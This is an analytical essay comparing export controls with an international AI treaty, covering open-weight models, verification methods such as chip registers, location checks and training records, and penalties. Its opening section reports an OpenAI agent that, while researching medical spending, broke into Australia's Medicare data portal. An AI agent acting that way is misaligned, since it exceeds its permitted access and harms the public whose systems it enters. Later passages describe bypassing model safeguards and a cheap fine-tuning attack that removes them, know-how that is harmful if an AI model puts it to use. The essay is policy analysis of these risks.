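Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then got into Medicare's statistics service and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

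OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach for another nine days.

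None of this involved a controlled export. OpenAI shipped no chips and gave no foreigner access to the agent or its weights. The agent only sent requests to a public website. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, then a week old, was meant to keep foreigners from using an American model, so it did not apply when one broke into a foreign government's computer.

Other rules might not have covered the agent either. A licence for releasing models, like the one in the MONITOR Act, would not by itself apply to an agent that a company uses only internally. MIRI's draft would ban training new models on that scale but place few limits on running one that already existed when the treaty took effect. A much more modest treaty could have helped by requiring companies to warn an affected government within a few days.

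Australia responded with plans for national law. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a new regulator would be able to penalise AI companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. Officials are also considering a criminal offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to prevent models they developed from causing harm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor but said similar incidents elsewhere could be more serious.

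These laws may well work on OpenAI, which presumably wants to keep its Australian customers. A country with few customers would have less leverage over a foreign developer. No Australian law can give inspectors the right to enter an American laboratory and check its AI agents before something goes wrong. That would require US consent, which a treaty could provide.

### Criminal customers

BIS has traditionally held that nothing is exported when a criminal group uses a closed model through a website, but the June order treated such use as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a considerable stretch, because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and someone who only asks the model questions never sees its weights or source code.

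The government could reply that a rival might ask a model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay counters that the regulations exclude compiled programs from deemed exports, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them. Mayer Brown adds that a bill pending in Congress would authorise BIS to regulate remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have that authority.

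Even on a firmer legal basis, nationality would be a poor way to identify criminals. The order reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which gave them access to abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. American criminals could have used the same method, and a licence requirement for foreigners would not have stopped them. The order cut them off only because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, including hospitals and banks.

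Developers usually guard against misuse by supervising how their own models are used. Anthropic screens questions to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A treaty could require companies in every member state to do the same, so that a criminal refused by one developer could not simply go to another. MIRI's draft focuses on training and has no such requirement. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty comes closer because it would require cloud companies to identify their customers.

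### The dispute over open weights

Supervision of this kind ends when a developer publishes a model's weights, and removing its built-in safeguards takes very little computing. Gomes describes an experiment in which ten hostile training examples compromised a model's safeguards for under $0.20.

Take a model with 7 billion weights and ten examples of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), each used five times. That makes 25,000 tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the total is

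6 × 7 × 10^9 × 25,000 ≈ 10^15 FLOP.

A single H100 could carry out this attack in a few seconds. The attack needs about a hundred-millionth of the 10^23 FLOP of further training that MIRI's draft would allow, so no practical compute threshold could prevent it. Gomes notes that the same attack worked on a closed model whose developer let customers train it further. However, the developer of a closed model can withdraw that service.

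The political dispute became heated in July 2026, when reports suggested that American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare. MIT Technology Review presented the wider debate as a contest between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, and the more cautious Amodei. Their positions may be closer than this suggests, since Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

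The remaining danger comes from models with dangerous capabilities. In September, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate that the leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, a capability that a company considers too dangerous to offer without restrictions could be in a model that anyone can download about half a year later.

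People who oppose restrictions worry about who would control AI without open models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in MIT Technology Review's report, thinks preventing concentrated power is the clearest argument for open models. Gomes adds that only 30 countries host public cloud centers with AI chips, so for most other countries an open model is one of the few ways to run advanced AI without depending on a foreign provider.

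Gomes also argues that restrictions would push users into unsupervised channels. The evidence for this is thinner. It includes cases of chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees used forbidden AI tools. People evade bans on hardware and office chatbots, but it doesn't follow that a rule against publishing a dangerous new model would leave more such models in circulation.

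A better argument against American restrictions is that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) reports that Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September. According to an August article in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China and would send more users to Chinese models. Another Just Security article argues that export controls would force developers to check who was downloading their models, which would destroy open access while doing little about misuse at home. Restrictions also face a constitutional difficulty because it is unclear whether model weights count as speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

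A ban on American companies using Chinese models would be an import restriction, and criminals would ignore it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. The obvious one is the supply of chips for training the next generation of models.

China's government is therefore better placed than the American one to limit dangerous open weights, but it has not decided whether to. President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source in July 2026, but in the same speech he called for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not yet settled the balance between the two. An agreement between the two governments could achieve more here than American controls alone, and it would not have to ban open models.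 According to an article in Tech Policy Press, governments should not prohibit open models but should require their developers, like anyone else, to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. China and the United States could both require dangerous-capability tests before publication, though this would not affect models people have already downloaded.

### Armies, small training runs and home-made chips

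Export controls usually don't apply when an army gives AI control of its own weapons, because nothing is exported. If a company sells such a weapon abroad, arms export controls apply, and the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty has criteria meant to keep sales from contributing to grave violations of human rights. But governments have never agreed which military uses of AI need especially strict treatment, as SIPRI observes, so licensing officers have little guidance. MIRI's draft would not solve this, because a model that recognises vehicles in aerial photographs can take far less compute to train than the draft's threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Only a rule about use would cover this case, and states have discussed one in separate talks on autonomous weapons.

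Better algorithms are a problem for both instruments. Gomes takes DeepSeek's R1, a strong model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite American chip controls, as evidence that such controls are not enough. That is a fair point about export controls, but a treaty limit on compute would have covered R1. Scher and colleagues estimate that it took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times their proposed cap. Their draft would not require approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP. If compute needs keep falling threefold a year, in just over four years a developer could match today's 10^24 FLOP models with a run that small. The draft's limits on research are meant to prevent this.

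A state that makes its own AI chips no longer needs an exporter's permission to get them. Other countries can refuse to sell it chipmaking machines, spare parts and design software, but these controls weaken as it learns to make its own. A treaty would work much better than these controls if the state joined, because inspectors could track its chips from the factory. If it stayed out, members would have to deny it equipment, impose sanctions and, in MIRI's plan, disrupt dangerous projects, so the treaty would depend partly on the same export controls it is meant to improve on.

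### Defining what a treaty covers

Opponents of a comprehensive treaty have the opposite objection, that it would cover too much. The term "AI" applies to spam filters, medical scanners, chatbots and targeting systems. Governments would struggle to define all of these in one text, let alone agree on rules for them. Yang points out that a handful of states hold nuclear arsenals, in known places and under chains of command, while most AI risk does not come from systems controlled in this way.

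The main proposals for limiting advanced AI define what they cover by compute, capability or use. The objection would be a good one against a treaty on everything called AI, but these proposals are narrower.

Compute is the easiest to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The EU's AI Act allows for this by letting developers rebut the presumption that a model above its 10^25 FLOP threshold poses systemic risk. Gomes objects that such thresholds suit the companies that train the largest models but miss the smaller models that people download and modify.

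A definition by capability is closer to what people fear. For example, a treaty could cover any model that can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. But nobody can test a model until it has been trained, and a test may miss abilities that appear later with better tools or instructions. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence by capability, but nobody could safely test whether an AI can destroy humanity, so in practice the draft relies on compute.

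Governments have found it easier to agree on particular uses of AI. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A promise like that is short and clear and leaves both countries free to develop whatever AI they like.

A rule about use would not have covered the agent in the Medicare breach, because research on medical spending is a harmless task. A compute threshold would probably have covered the agent's model, along with many harmless agents running on models of the same size. A capability rule would have covered the agent only if OpenAI had been required to test internal systems and the tests had shown that the agent could break into a server.

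A treaty would need all three definitions to cover most of the six cases, which would make it nearly as broad as its opponents fear. Separate agreements would be easier to define, and a state that refused to limit its armed forces could still join one on open weights or incident reports.

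## Whether compliance could be checked

Officials who enforce export controls need to know where the controlled chips are and who is using them. Under the American rule of November 2026, they also need to know roughly how much computing a data center gives each Chinese-headquartered customer.

Inspectors enforcing a treaty on AI development would also have to find out what the known chips are computing and whether there are others that nobody has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the first task into two checks. When a developer declares its training runs, inspectors must confirm that the declaration is true and that it accounts for all the chips' working time.

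A method of checking compliance may be good enough for export controls but not for a treaty, because treaty inspectors may have to beat a government. Export enforcement mostly has to beat smugglers and shell companies, who will stop if evasion costs more than it earns. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that states might spend billions of dollars on deception, and suggest aiming for checks that make a forbidden training run take at least 100 times as long.

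### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of dozens of methods for checking compliance. "High" means that they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing innovation in a year. They also estimated how long methods would take to design and introduce, assuming political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They have low confidence in most of these estimates.

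| Method | Feasibility and time | Cost to secrecy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | High, under 1 year | Shows who owns what, and where | Misses undeclared chips |
| Location check by signal delay | High, 2–4 years | Low | A stolen key lets another computer answer |
| Guarded perimeters at data centers | High, under 2 years | Foreign monitors on site | Covers known sites only |
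| Satellite images | High, under 1 year | Very low | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Power use as a sign of training | Medium, under 1 year | Low | An operator can disguise the pattern |
| Records of training runs | High, under 1 year | Very high unless encrypted | The records may be false |
| Re-running parts of the records | Medium, 1–5 years | High without a trusted site | A large run can be split into small ones |
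| Secure device beside each chip | Medium, 2–5 years | Low if it works | Unproven against a state |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and spies | High, under 1 year | Staff may reveal trade secrets | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty |

Researchers have only recently turned to more technical methods, such as devices built into chips or attached to them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, including a 2024 review by Wasil and colleagues. It lists ten kinds of method from that review, among them inspections, satellite images and financial intelligence, and none involves such a device. Several of the newer proposals rely on them.

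### Counting chips and checking where they are

A register records each chip's owner and location, and owners must update it whenever they sell or move a chip. Registering new chips is the easier part because fewer than 20 factories make them. Tracking them after that means following paperwork. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders and distributors, who pass many on to small resellers around the world.

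Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, assess ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. They rate the effectiveness of document checks as low because a determined smuggler can forge documents. BIS's existing records show how many chips a buyer has been sent over time but not how many it still has, because most buyers don't have to report their stocks.

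A location check uses the speed of light, rather than paperwork, to establish how far away a chip could be. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 km. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 37 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 3,700 km away. The operator can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a chip can't seem nearer than it is.

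Precision matters most near borders, where *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests also using records of the route the signal took through the network. A chip in a warehouse cannot respond to the check, so the check provides little information about a shipment until someone installs the chips.

The weak point is the chip's key, because anyone who extracted it from a chip in China could put it in a computer in Malaysia, which would then respond as if it were the chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips would withstand a state with physical access to them, so they allow two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald think the security features in existing chips are good enough for export controls, and rate the method highly effective. The two assessments are compatible because a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, unlike a state, is unlikely to have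 the laboratory needed to extract a key.

Inspectors can also visit. They compare serial numbers with the register and test a random sample, which needn't be large. Suppose a hall should contain 10,000 chips and the operator has sold 2% of them and put dummies in their place. An inspector who tests 100 chips at random has a chance of finding at least one dummy of

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

Testing 200 chips raises this to 98%. But the inspector has to check that each chip works, not just read its label. According to a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, smugglers filled a site with non-working replica servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm while inspectors were there.

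Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but an operator could stage them or fake the pictures with AI. Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking a customer, at short notice, to send back a few randomly chosen chips. This requires no travel by the inspector, and a customer that has secretly resold its chips can't comply.

### Chips that nobody has declared

None of these checks finds a chip that was never registered. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which puts the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them and attributed 1.12 million to China in general. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI searched only for the largest facilities, and the ones it has identified hold 15% of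 the total.

Even if governments found 99% of the chips, about 200,000 would still be missing. If these were all as fast as H100s and ran together at 40% of peak speed, they could perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold at which Belfield's proposed agency would begin to regulate, in about 15 days. A real cheat would take longer, because the missing chips would be scattered among many owners and linking distant sites slows training.

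Satellites can help identify the largest data centers by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this detection reliable above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of only about 500 data centers above that size worldwide, few enough to investigate one by one. Below that size, there are far more candidates and the buildings look less distinctive.

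How much this matters depends on the treaty's limit. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, again at 40% of peak, would reach various limits in these times:

- **10^24 FLOP**, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, in 3 days.
- **10^25 FLOP**, where the EU's extra duties begin, in 29 days.
- **10^26 FLOP**, Belfield's threshold, in nearly 10 months.

Intelligence agencies can also look for unusual demand on the electricity grid. That works less well if the site has its own generator, and Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers could power 100,000 H100s. Secret projects also leave traces in bank records, since the chips and cooling equipment cost so much.

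Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the limit were lowered, the search for hidden chips would be the first part of verification to fail. Factories are hard to hide and monitored chips stay monitored, but inspectors could easily miss a small room of servers. They think inspectors could contain this problem by tracking every new chip from the day the treaty starts. Nobody could then add to the hidden stock, so the search would need to succeed only once. The search grows larger with each year that chips go unregistered.

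### What the known chips are doing

Developers would keep a record of each training run, including the code, the data and copies of the weights saved along the way, so that inspectors could check the work of declared chips. Inspectors would pick a few segments at random and rerun them. If rerunning a segment from one saved copy of the weights produced the next, the record of that segment would probably be genuine. Inspectors would then add up the computing in all the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time.

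Enforcing a low cap on training runs would require a precise count of the computation each data center performs. A declared data center with 20,000 H100s running at 40% of peak performs about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If its records account for 95% of this, the unexplained 5% is about 10^24 FLOP, enough for a whole training run at MIRI's cap. The same gap would hardly matter under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because it would be only 1% of the limit.

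Re-running is also difficult in practice. A computer may round numbers slightly differently the second time, so an honest record may not match exactly. Baker and colleagues list this among the problems to solve. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) is an attempt to reproduce a model's answers exactly without slowing the chips. Someone could also hide a large run by dividing it into several that look unrelated. Scher and Thiergart would make this harder by requiring every run to start from provably random weights, so that no run could continue an earlier one.

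The biggest drawback is the risk to secrecy, because the records contain a company's most valuable information. Inspectors would have to re-run the recorded computations in a data center that both sides trusted not to leak, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that setting one up would take one to six years. American and Chinese companies are unlikely to hand over their model weights before such a center exists.

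Researchers are therefore looking for evidence that reveals less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a monitor at the data center's connection to the outside world, where it computes a short digital fingerprint of all traffic and records the time. The operator must later show, on request, that the declared work produces the same fingerprints. This would expose undeclared work without watching each chip, but it would not show whether the declared work is allowed. The data center's doors would also need to be guarded, because someone could carry a model out on a disk.

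Power use reveals still less. Training makes thousands of chips start and stop together, and when Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, the data center's consumption jumped by tens of megawatts at a time. An operator could hide these jumps at little cost by starting the servers gradually. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes an experiment with a finer measurement, the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip. The chip trained models, ran finished ones and did work unrelated to AI, and in some recordings the training was hidden inside what the operator had declared as ordinary use. This is the right kind of test, but hidden training would be much harder to detect in a data center with thousands of chips and a hostile owner.

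Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about grouping chips in sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones between sets. A set can run a finished model and send out text, but it can't exchange the far larger volumes of data needed to train efficiently across thousands of chips. Inspectors would check the cables and watch them with cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within one or two years, but warn that better methods for training across distant sites could defeat it.

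The most ambitious idea is a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could check the chip's memory against the declared work or stop the chip from running without a valid licence. Technicians could fit some versions to existing chips. Each government would have to be sure that the other had not built in a secret way around the device, and inspecting a finished processor for one is an unsolved problem. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around devices on and beside the chips until much more research is done.

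### People who know

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology and could be in place soonest. Baker and colleagues count them, along with national intelligence, among six layers of verification. Inspectors interview engineers separately and look for inconsistencies, while a protected channel lets staff report violations in confidence. Limiting the channel to treaty violations would reduce the risk to trade secrets.

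Insiders are much more likely to expose a large secret project than a small one. Suppose each person who knows about a forbidden project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is over 99% with 500 people, but 18% with 20. The assumption of independence is generous, because a government can choose loyal staff and threaten all of them at once. Formal whistleblower protections also do little for an engineer whose family lives under that government. AI may make whistleblowing a weaker check, since a project that leaves most of its programming to AI agents needs fewer people.

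### A limit that loses force

Even a limit that inspectors could check perfectly would become less effective as training methods improved. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the idea of "effective compute", which is the compute used multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some earlier date. At the threefold yearly gain assumed in MIRI's draft, the gain after two years is 3 × 3 = 9, and a run at a limit of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of

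9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The developer has obeyed the limit and built a model that would once have taken nine times as much computing.

Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency differ. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, all of about three to four times a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gain directly by training small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times a year. But their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of MIRI's cap, and the gains may be greater in larger runs.

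The table shows the effective compute, in FLOP, of a run at a fixed limit of 10^24. The last row uses a hypothetical faster rate.

| Gain per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 4 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |

The limit could be lowered as training becomes more efficient, but each reduction would make cheating easier to hide. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. If training became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^23 after two years to keep the models it allows from becoming more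 capable. Nine H100s can do that much computation in a year, and they would nearly fit in one server.

Recent data from OpenAI suggest that progress may be getting faster. In November 2026 the company published the loss of 13 of its models on its own code. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

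This doesn't mean that efficiency is improving seven times as fast, because a model's loss also falls when the developer uses more compute, which a treaty limit would catch. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once while also using more compute. On this reading, much of the acceleration is catching up, and the rate should settle down.

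Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes show no such break, which fits a cautious reading. METR has hypothesized that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, a difference the loss figures would not capture.

Either way, the finding is a problem for a fixed compute limit. If the acceleration lasts, the threefold rate may be much too low. If it was a burst of accumulated research, efficiency can still jump within months, and a panel that revised the limit once a year could act too late. Negotiators would be wise to set the first limit with a wide margin and give someone the power to change it quickly.

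OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they reach a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Better algorithms would not weaken such a limit, because it applies to the result of training, not the compute used. However, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies' figures are hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

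A limit on loss would also be harder to check. Inspectors can count chips without access to a model, but to measure its loss they would have to run it on text its developer had never seen, and make sure the developer had not given them a weaker model.

### Whether this is enough for a first agreement

Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon, because governments can admit inspectors and cameras instead of relying on chips that can report their own activity. As a last resort, inspectors who can't tell what a group of chips is doing can have them unplugged and check that they stay unplugged.

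A modest first agreement might require the United States and China to register every data center above 10 megawatts, admit inspectors, and announce training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Satellites would probably find an unregistered site of that size. A smaller site would take most of a year or longer to reach 10^26 FLOP, and linking several small sites would involve more staff and purchases. Inspectors wouldn't have to catch every violation, as long as the chance of detection and the penalty together outweighed the gain from cheating.

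Sceptics can accept all this and still refuse to sign. Nobody knows where all the existing chips are, and the hidden ones would matter most to a government that planned to cheat. Scher and Thiergart themselves say that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research before they can be used. The methods available now depend on the inspected state granting access, and it could stop doing so once it had something to hide. A treaty could treat refusal as a violation, but the refusal would only alert the other side, not reveal how far the secret project had got.

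The sceptics are right about strict limits, because inspectors using today's methods could not be confident that nobody had passed 10^24 FLOP, and they would be even less confident under a lower limit. The supporters have the better case on registration and notice of very large runs, because a violation would be large and slow, and so easier to detect. Such an agreement would not stop dangerous development by itself, but it would give governments an inventory of chips and practice in inspecting each other, both of which a stricter treaty would need.

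### Tools that both routes would share

Much of this inventory could come from export enforcement. Avellar and Grunewald recommend their checks for export controls but expect they could later help monitor international agreements. Location checks, site inspections and sampling of shipment records would work in much the same way under a treaty as under export controls. So would the ownership checks that companies make before a sale, searching corporate filings for a customer's hidden links. Auditors could also compare the computing that a cloud provider supplied to each customer with what that customer was entitled to. Such audits are useful now because of the new American limit on renting to Chinese companies, and under a treaty they could help find a customer secretly assembling a large training run.

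Export controls could also make a treaty easier to check. If fewer countries have large numbers of advanced chips, inspectors have fewer places to visit and fewer governments have to agree to let them in.

Ordinary export licensing rarely involves re-running training records or searching for a rival state's undeclared data centers. Nobody has a commercial reason to build a data center that both Washington and Beijing trust, so governments that want one will have to pay for it.

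A treaty would also require changing who controls the tools it shares with export controls. BIS can order an American company to track its chips abroad and keep the results to itself. China would not accept a location check whose keys and servers were under American control, and might reasonably suspect that the same device could switch its chips off. For a treaty, engineers from both countries would have to examine the design, and the United States would have to let foreigners check chips on its own soil as well as abroad. If BIS and Nvidia design the first location checks without considering these requirements, negotiators may have to start again.

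## How violations are punished, and the record of chip controls

Detection deters violations only if a penalty follows. By the earlier rule, cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection times the penalty, *p* × *F*, exceeds the gain *G*. Export controls carry many penalties, but most fall on companies, while a treaty's would fall on governments. The governments that matter most for AI are also the hardest to punish.

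### What a company risks

Under the Export Control Reform Act, anyone who wilfully breaks American export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties of up to about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty for selling more than seven million drives to the Chinese company Huawei. The US Bureau of Industry and Security put the penalty at slightly over twice Seagate's profit on the sales. When a fine is twice the profit, cheating is unprofitable on average only if the chance of detection is above one half. That rate is hard to reach for an agency that has to trace chips through shell companies, so the threat of prison probably deters individual smugglers more than fines do.

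Blacklisting can do far more damage than a fine, which also makes lifting it a valuable concession in a negotiation. In April 2018 BIS barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, because it had lied about disciplining staff involved in illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE relied on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump intervened after an appeal from Xi Jinping, and BIS lifted the ban in exchange for a $1 billion fine, $400 million held in escrow and new management.

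The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some goods made abroad. In 2020 the United States used it to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips in Taiwan. The rule works only as long as factories need American tools and know who their customers are. In 2024, engineers who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a TSMC chip that another Chinese company had apparently ordered. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million such chips.

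A buyer in China with no American suppliers and no assets abroad has little to fear from these penalties, because American courts can imprison only people whom police in the United States or a friendly country can arrest.

### What a government risks

The basic penalty for breaking a treaty is that the other parties stop complying too. Under the Vienna Convention, a serious breach by one party can entitle the others to suspend or end the treaty. With an AI treaty, the others would respond by racing. This threat is credible because racing was the better reply to a racing rival in both of the earlier games, but carrying it out leaves both sides worse off than under the agreement.

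Members could instead withdraw benefits, such as imported chips, technical help or voting rights. The IAEA's board has similar powers. A small country that imports all its AI chips would feel the loss within a year or two, as its hardware aged. The United States and China would feel it much less, because they have their own chip designers and large stocks of chips.

The UN Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, but China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto a resolution. China and the United States, the two leading AI states, could therefore block sanctions against themselves and their friends. Even without a veto, the process can be slow. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Council in February 2003, but the Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. A coalition can impose its own sanctions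 without a Council vote, but its members lose some trade, and the target can turn to countries outside the coalition.

MIRI's draft treaty goes furthest, allowing members to use force against a violator's AI infrastructure if milder measures fail. In practice, this means sabotaging or bombing data centers. Unlike a fine, this could take away what the violator gained as well as punish the attempt. If the project might kill everyone, it is also hard to think of a lesser penalty that would be proportionate.

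There are still serious objections to military strikes. The United States and China have nuclear weapons, and neither could be sure how the other would respond to an attack on its territory. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it. Intelligence can be wrong, particularly about what a building full of ordinary-looking servers is computing. A strike may also only drive a programme into hiding. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put much more money into a secret nuclear weapons programme.

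The threat of force is believable against a small state with one large data center, but for the two states whose compliance matters most, the realistic penalty is the end of the agreement. This is a disadvantage of a treaty with them compared with export controls, which can at least hurt Chinese companies, though they don't penalize those companies for training a dangerous model.

### Chips built to fit the rules

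The American chip controls have now run for four years, long enough to compare the rules with what happened. In outline:

| Date | Change in US policy | Result for Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on speed and on links between chips | A100 and H100 stopped, A800 and H800 allowed |
| October 2023 | Link test dropped, density test added | A800 and H800 stopped, H20 allowed |
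| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | H20 stopped |
| July–August 2025 | Licences promised for a share of revenue | H20 allowed |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Case-by-case review of faster chips | H200 allowed |
| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale rental abroad | No direct change |

The first rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 was just over the first minimum and exactly at the second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, and then the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links to other chips.

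Slower links between chips hinder training, but engineers can work around them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls and could lawfully sell in China until late 2023. The best-known Chinese success under the controls was therefore partly due to a badly chosen threshold.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself. It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, to stop buyers from combining many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20. It performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

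148 × 16 = 2,368 TPP.

The lower tier of the controls began at a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400. The H20 had an area of 814 square millimetres and a performance density of about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which a chip of its speed needed a licence. It had only 15% of the H100's processing power, but it had more memory and faster access to it, so it was much better at running trained models than its TPP suggests.

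Any numerical threshold encourages companies to design products just below it, and a treaty that limited chips or training runs would have the same problem. The controls still put Chinese buyers at a disadvantage, because a chip with 15% of an H100's computing power is poorly suited to large training runs. However, BIS took a year to close the first gap, which is a long time given how fast AI develops.

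### Reversals over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H20s to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration said it would grant the licences. The Commerce Secretary linked the decision to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales.

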